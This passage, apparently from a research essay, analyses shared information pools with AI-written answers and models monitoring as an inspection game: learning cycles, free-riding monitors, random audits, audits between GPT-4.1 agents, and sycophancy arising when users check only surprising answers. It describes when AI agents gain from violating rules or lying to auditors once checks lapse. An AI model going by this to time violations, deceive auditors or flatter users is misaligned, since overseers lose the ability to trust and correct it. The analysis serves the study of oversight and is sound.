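Le derived a formula for how imperfect copying and AI-written text add to the number of people who must pay. In the example above, the paying share rises from 44% to 54% if copying also garbles 5% of answers, and to 63% if copying is perfect but an AI writes 30% of the pool. The accuracy of copying stays at 0.8 in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal that more people must pay to maintain the pool.

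A larger share of fresh answers is needed when the AI takes a majority vote, giving the most common answer in its data instead of sampling one, because a new answer then has no effect until it outnumbers the old one. In a simulation with a cost of 0.3 and a 5% rate of change, switching from sampling to majority vote raised the share needed from 12% to 32%.

The strict paradox depends on everyone facing the same cost of finding out. When Le spread costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, the AI raised the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.84. The gain went to the people with high costs.

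### When free advice replaces a query

Even a single agent can make worse decisions after receiving accurate advice, because the advice may stop it from finding out more. Chen, Lin and Huang's *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies a decision-maker who receives AI advice, chooses how much more information to buy and then acts. It measures the quality of the final decision without subtracting the cost of the information.

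In one example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition, where treatment is worth 1, a 60% chance of a condition that treatment would worsen, where it is worth −3, and a 10% chance of a severe condition, where it is worth 3. Without advice, the doctor pays for tests, and the decision is worth 0.364 on average. If an AI system reveals without error whether the condition is severe, the doctor treats the severe cases. In the other cases, treatment looks bad enough that the doctor neither treats nor tests, and so misses the mild cases that treatment would help. The average value of the decision falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is still better off overall, because skipping the tests saves 0.244.

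Chen and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states, however many actions are available, if the cost of information is the expected reduction in a standard measure of uncertainty. With two states, advice can only raise the probability of one and lower that of the other. With three or more, it can settle one distinction between states and leave the agent unwilling to investigate another. As the advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better.

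The harbour has only two states, so a free hint couldn't make an agent's answer less accurate on average that morning. But the theory covers one decision-maker whose findings nobody else uses. In a shared pool, when advice replaces a query, later agents have one fewer answer to copy, so advice that helps each agent today may still make the pool worse.

### Remedies and their costs

Agents can copy first and query the oracle if the copy fails, a strategy from *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007). Le proved that this strategy can be stable if checking an answer costs less than c(1 − c), which is 0.16 in the example. If a check costs 0.1, about 78% of agents check what they copy, the rest copy blindly, and everyone earns 0.875. Only about 10% of agents query the oracle in a given round, down from 44%. The critical learning rate rises from 11.25 to about 51.

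The remedy works only if agents can test answers before relying on them. Code is a good candidate because an agent can check whether it runs, but nobody can check a forecast until it is too late to change it.

If each answer carries the date of its original query and everyone copies the newest, one query is enough for everybody, as in the harbour example. The original paradox then returns, and no positive share of agents querying the oracle can remain stable. Yet if all agents queried every third round, they would average 0.84, more than they earn in the stable equilibrium. If one agent were assigned to query every round, nearly all the others would earn 0.9. However, agents must keep the original date when they copy an answer, because reposting an old answer under today's date makes the pool look fresher than it is.

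A designer could set a minimum query rate. If every agent must query at random in at least 20% of rounds, agents make fewer voluntary queries, and the total query rate stays at 44%. The average payoff doesn't improve, but the critical learning rate rises to about 16, and the accuracy of copying can't settle below 64%. A minimum of about two-thirds would bring the average payoff to 0.82, but someone would have to enforce it, since each agent could earn 0.86 by copying instead. The designer would also need to know how fast the world changes.

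Charging a small fee of about 0.04 for each copied answer, divided among the agents that queried, would also raise the share of agents that pay to query the oracle to two-thirds. The system would have to verify that agents selling answers had queried the oracle and weren't reselling an old answer.

Attention can also reward informed agents. In simulations by de Courson and colleagues, agents benefited from having others listen to them, and some followers sought out unusual opinions. With a moderate reward for attention, informed agents survived and followers became more accurate than the informed. If the reward was too small or too large, informed agents died out. Followers could also fake originality by adopting the minority view. When informed agents were right only 52% of the time, fakers were hard to detect and the gain in accuracy disappeared, but it returned for questions that were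 easier to predict.

The same simulations suggest that simple reputation systems can backfire. When followers chose sources by accuracy and dropped the worst performers, they tended to drop informed agents. Those agents were more accurate on average, but their independent mistakes made their records more variable.

*Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2026) models agents who answer the same question in turn and earn a bonus for choosing the less popular answer. A strong consensus normally makes a query pointless, because the result is unlikely to change the agent's mind. The bonus can make the agent nearly indifferent between the answers, so that a query is worth buying again.

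But this doesn't keep agents querying forever if each query has a fixed fee. With even starting odds and a fee of 0.1, the expected number of queries is at most 25, however long the sequence is. A bonus that is too large also leads agents to give answers they believe are wrong.

A coordinator can assign who queries. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extends the simulations of Collins and colleagues to three AI systems and people of differing ability. Collective accuracy was 0.578 when people chose sources at random and 0.926 when a coordinator told each person how to learn and from whom. The coordinator had to track how well every person and every method performed, and in practice that information would itself be costly to gather.

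People may also need such guidance when they buy answers directly. Bhatt and colleagues gave participants mathematics questions worth 10 points each and let them buy an AI's answer for 3 points or a human's for 7. Participants who decided for themselves when to buy got 58% right, slightly less than the 60% scored by those who had no help available. Suggestions about when to buy raised accuracy to 61%. Accuracy rose to 65% when participants who got a question wrong had to buy an answer to the next question of the same type.

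## Does it hold when the costly signal is a monitor?

Monitoring creates a similar paradox. When monitors check often, violations become rare and each check looks like a waste of money, but if they stop checking, violations become worthwhile again. An equilibrium exists between frequent checking and none, but learning agents tend to circle it or move away from it, even when they adjust slowly.

A monitor pays to learn how another agent is behaving, and that agent can adapt its behaviour when checks become more or less common. By contrast, an asset is worth the same whether or not anyone buys a signal about it, and a harbour is open or closed regardless of who asks.

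### The inspection game

Game theorists model this situation as the inspection game. One agent chooses whether to violate a rule, and a monitor chooses whether to inspect. Suppose a violation earns the agent 1 if nobody inspects and costs it 4 if the monitor does. An inspection costs 1, and catching a violation is worth 10 to the monitor. If v is the violation rate and λ is the share of cases that monitors pay to inspect, then

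gain from violating = (1 − λ) − 4λ = 1 − 5λ

gain from inspecting = 10v − 1

Both gains are zero when monitors inspect 20% of cases and agents violate the rule in 10%. This is the only equilibrium.

| Change | Inspection | Violation | Undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Penalty rises from 4 to 9 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Inspection cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 4% |
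| Gain from violating rises from 1 to 2 | 33% | 10% | 6.7% |

A higher penalty reduces inspection but leaves violation unchanged, because each side's rate has to make the other side indifferent. Lowering the cost of inspection does reduce violation. Noise in the Grossman-Stiglitz market works like the penalty, changing how many agents pay for information but not how informative the price is.

A higher penalty may still reduce violations if agents never reach the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulated 1,000 potential violators and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers. Violations almost always died out when the penalty was either very high or barely enough to cancel the gain, and were most likely to take over at penalties in between. However, a strategy that dies out in these simulations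 can never return. An AI agent that occasionally tried a violation would find that it gained from violating again once monitors had stopped inspecting.

### Why learning doesn't lead to the equilibrium

Under replicator dynamics, the two rates change as follows:

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(1 − 5λ)

dλ/dt = λ(1 − λ)(10v − 1)

In the Grossman-Stiglitz market, the gain from paying for information falls as more traders pay for it, but the gain from inspecting doesn't depend on how many monitors inspect. It falls only after violators have responded by committing fewer violations, and by then there is too much inspection.

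Let a be the gap between v and 10%, and b the gap between λ and 20%. When both gaps are small,

da/dt = −0.45b

db/dt = 1.6a

The solution is a closed loop around the equilibrium, and each circuit takes 2π/√(0.45 × 1.6), or about 7.4, units of time. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that larger deviations also follow closed loops. If 30% of agents are violating and monitors are inspecting 20% of cases, the population keeps returning to that state. During each circuit, violation falls as low as 1.4%, and inspection ranges from 3% to 53%.

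Over a full loop, both rates average exactly their equilibrium values. The equations imply that undetected violations also average 8% of cases, as in equilibrium. Circling therefore doesn't increase undetected violations on average, but it concentrates them in bursts.

Multiplicative weights make the loops grow. If both sides update at the same time with learning rate η, each round enlarges a small loop by a factor of

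√(1 + 0.72η²)

This is greater than 1 at any positive learning rate, so there is no safe range like the one in the market. At η = 0.1, each loop takes about 74 rounds and is 30% larger than the last. At η = 0.01, each is about 3% larger.

At η = 1, the equilibrium breaks down quickly. If violation starts at 12% instead of 10%, it swings between 4% and 39% in the first ten rounds. Inspection then jumps to 97% and drives violation below 1% for about twenty rounds. During that time monitors almost stop inspecting, and by round 40 violation has reached 96%.

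Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* proves a general version of this for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, players who start anywhere else move towards states where at least one option's probability is close to zero. In two-player games with a single equilibrium and small enough learning rates, the probabilities of some options repeatedly fall close to zero and recover, so violation would not disappear permanently.

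Cheung's theorem assumes a zero-sum game. The inspection game is not zero-sum, because a caught violator loses 4 while the monitor gains 9 after costs, but it can be converted into a zero-sum game without changing how anyone learns. Multiplicative weights depend only on payoff differences between an agent's own options, so the conversion can halve the monitor's payoffs, double its learning rate, and add payments that the recipient's own choice can't affect. Cheung also assumes payoffs between −1 and 1 and learning rates of at most 1/4. After rescaling, the theorem covers this game up to η of about 0.056. At higher rates, the calculation above shows only that small deviations grow.

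Reducing the learning rate over time is not a reliable remedy either. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, found that players move away from the equilibrium even with some decreasing learning rates.

Gradual forgetting helps here, although it made the market less stable. If both sides discount 10% of their accumulated log-odds each round, small deviations die out at learning rates below about 0.49. Near that limit, the resting point moves to about 8% violation and 30% inspection. Taking turns also helps. If monitors respond to the violation rate agents have just chosen, small loops stop growing but don't shrink at any η below about 2.4.

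### When several monitors can check

Monitors can free-ride on one another, much like agents that share an oracle's answers. Suppose every monitor gains 10 when a violation is caught, whoever catches it. Each would then prefer that another monitor pay for the inspection.

Adding monitors can therefore reduce the number of violations they catch. If agents make honest mistakes in a fixed 30% of cases, a single monitor inspects every case and catches every mistake. Two monitors that decide independently catch 89% of the mistakes in equilibrium, and ten catch 70%.

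The loss is smaller when violators adapt, because they violate more as soon as the chance of an inspection drops below 20%. With ten monitors, each inspects about 2.2% of cases, and the chance that at least one inspects is still 20%. The violation rate rises from 10% to 12%, and it can't exceed 12.5% no matter how many monitors there are.

Free-riding also makes the equilibrium more stable. The gain from inspecting now falls as others inspect more, which restores the direct negative feedback of the Grossman-Stiglitz market. With two monitors per case, replicator dynamics spiral into the equilibrium. Simultaneous multiplicative weights are stable up to η of about 0.14 with two monitors and about 0.26 with ten. These figures assume that monitors choose independently, which copies of one model might not do.

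In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention free-riding as a problem when several AI auditors check one model's work. They also warn of unnecessary escalation and of chains of false alarms when auditors influence one another.

### Committing to random checks

A fixed random inspection rate avoids the cycle. If monitors always inspect 25% of cases, an agent that violates loses 0.25 on average, so agents learn to comply whatever their learning rate. The inspection rate doesn't respond to their behaviour, so there is no feedback to make them overshoot.

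A fixed inspection rate can also cost much less. Suppose catching a violation prevents damage worth 10. At the mixed equilibrium, inspections cost 0.2 per case and undetected violations cost 0.8, for a total of 1. The fixed rate costs 0.25 once violations have stopped. A rate of 21% would cost even less, but under replicator dynamics the violation rate would take five times as long to fall from 10% to 1%.

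The commitment to inspect is hard to keep. Once nobody violates the rule, every inspection loses money, and a monitor that learns from its own results will stop inspecting. The monitor therefore can't be allowed to choose whether to inspect. For example, a separate program could select the cases, and the monitor's budget could be fixed. Even then, whoever controls the program may be tempted to lower the inspection rate.

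A fixed inspection rate can also fail completely if the designer misjudges the incentives. If violating actually earns 2, deterrence requires inspecting a third of cases. If the rate is fixed at 25%, every agent would eventually learn to violate, whereas monitors that respond to results would keep the violation rate near 10% on average under replicator dynamics.

The checks also have to be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods and finds an equilibrium in which the inspector chooses at random when to inspect. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a user whose chance of checking an AI system's answer depends on how far it is from what she already believed. The company behind the system takes this into account when choosing its answers, so if she mostly checks surprising ones, it has a reason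 to tell her what she expects to hear.

### Do users stop checking systems they trust?

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, a trusting agent checks its partner every round until it has seen enough cooperation, then checks only occasionally. If the threshold is three cooperative rounds and the agent then has a 25% chance of checking each round, it checks a reliable partner about 15 times in 50 rounds. A partner that starts cheating after the third round is caught after about four rounds.

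Trust of this kind can increase cooperation because it lowers the cost of conditional cooperation. When Perret and colleagues added trusting strategies and a strategy that exploits them to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose at every monitoring cost they tried. Reducing the chance of later checks from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation. At 4%, an exploiting partner would keep cheating for about 21 rounds. Perret and colleagues kept the threshold and the checking rate fixed, so the model doesn't show whether agents would gradually learn to check too little.

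Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, applied the idea to users and AI developers. Safe development lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, while the punishment for unsafe development lowers it by only 0.1, so most of the deterrent has to come from users abandoning systems they find to be unsafe. If everyone initially adopts the system, the payoffs imply that safe development is worthwhile for the developer as long as more than about 11% of users check at least sometimes.

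Under replicator dynamics, developers came to build safe systems when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When a check reduced it by 0.5, an eighth of the benefit from a safe system, behavior cycled. Users stopped checking once systems were safe, developers stopped making them safe, and users started checking again. When a check reduced the payoff by 1, developers ended up building unsafe systems that nobody used.

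Agents that used Q-learning did better, because random exploration kept several user strategies in use. When agents explored 10% of the time, 56% of developers stayed safe even when a check cost 2. With 1% exploration and a higher learning rate, all developers were unsafe once a check cost 1.5. Mistaken payments similarly stabilized the cobweb market.

Social influence could reduce checking further. In a simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), feedback between users cut the verification rate from 29% to 0.4%. The model is not calibrated to real users, though. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) also notes that the research it reviews never directly tested whether trust reduces verification in everyday chatbot use.

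Checking is easier to sustain when errors don't adapt to it. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models AI agents that buy answers from language models and resell them. Agents can pay to verify an answer, and they do so to protect future income, because a customer who receives a false answer leaves for good. They verify more when more customers would suffer badly from an error. The language models produce errors at a fixed rate, so verification remains useful however much of it agents do.

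### Audits between language models

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits between two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A Trader proposed trades, and a Risk Manager approved or rejected them. The Trader could attach up to four checkable claims, such as whether the trade was within the risk limit. The Risk Manager audited each proposal with a set probability. Bańka and Chudziak ran each setting five times, with 200 proposals per run. About half the proposals were acceptable but close to the limits.

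When the Trader attached claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of these borderline proposals at every audit rate from 0% to 100%. Without claims, it approved about 9% with no audits and none when it audited every proposal. In this comparison, fewer than 1% of approvals with claims broke the rules, even with no audits.

At an audit rate of 30%, Bańka and Chudziak also varied the Trader's incentives:

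| Reward for approval | Penalty if caught | Audit rate needed to deter lying | Approvals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

They interpret the low rates as deterrence. But if audits catch every lie and reports cost the same to write, their formula gives the values in the third column, which show that lying would have been profitable in two of the three cases. Violations were also rare without audits, so GPT-4.1 may have tended not to lie anyway, or been poor at exploiting the opportunity. Bad approvals stayed at 0.6% when each audit checked only one claim, but those audits almost never found a problem, so they are also weak evidence of deterrence.

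The experiment doesn't test the inspection cycle, because Bańka and Chudziak set the audit rate themselves. The Risk Manager could not stop auditing to save money, and the agents did not learn from one proposal to the next.

Agarwal and colleagues trained both the monitored model and its monitor, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model. One copy wrote code or declined to answer, and the other could submit a test intended to expose a bug. With fixed rewards, the first copy still gave wrong answers about 60% of the time after training. When an algorithm repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair performed, wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%.

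This is some evidence that adjusting incentives during training can keep monitoring useful, although each method had only one training run. Part of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. On 400 new programming tasks, the model trained with changing rewards gave fewer wrong answers than the one trained with a fixed reward (57% against 84%), but it also solved fewer tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained the two models in turn, so their experiment doesn't show whether simultaneous learning would produce the outward spiral.
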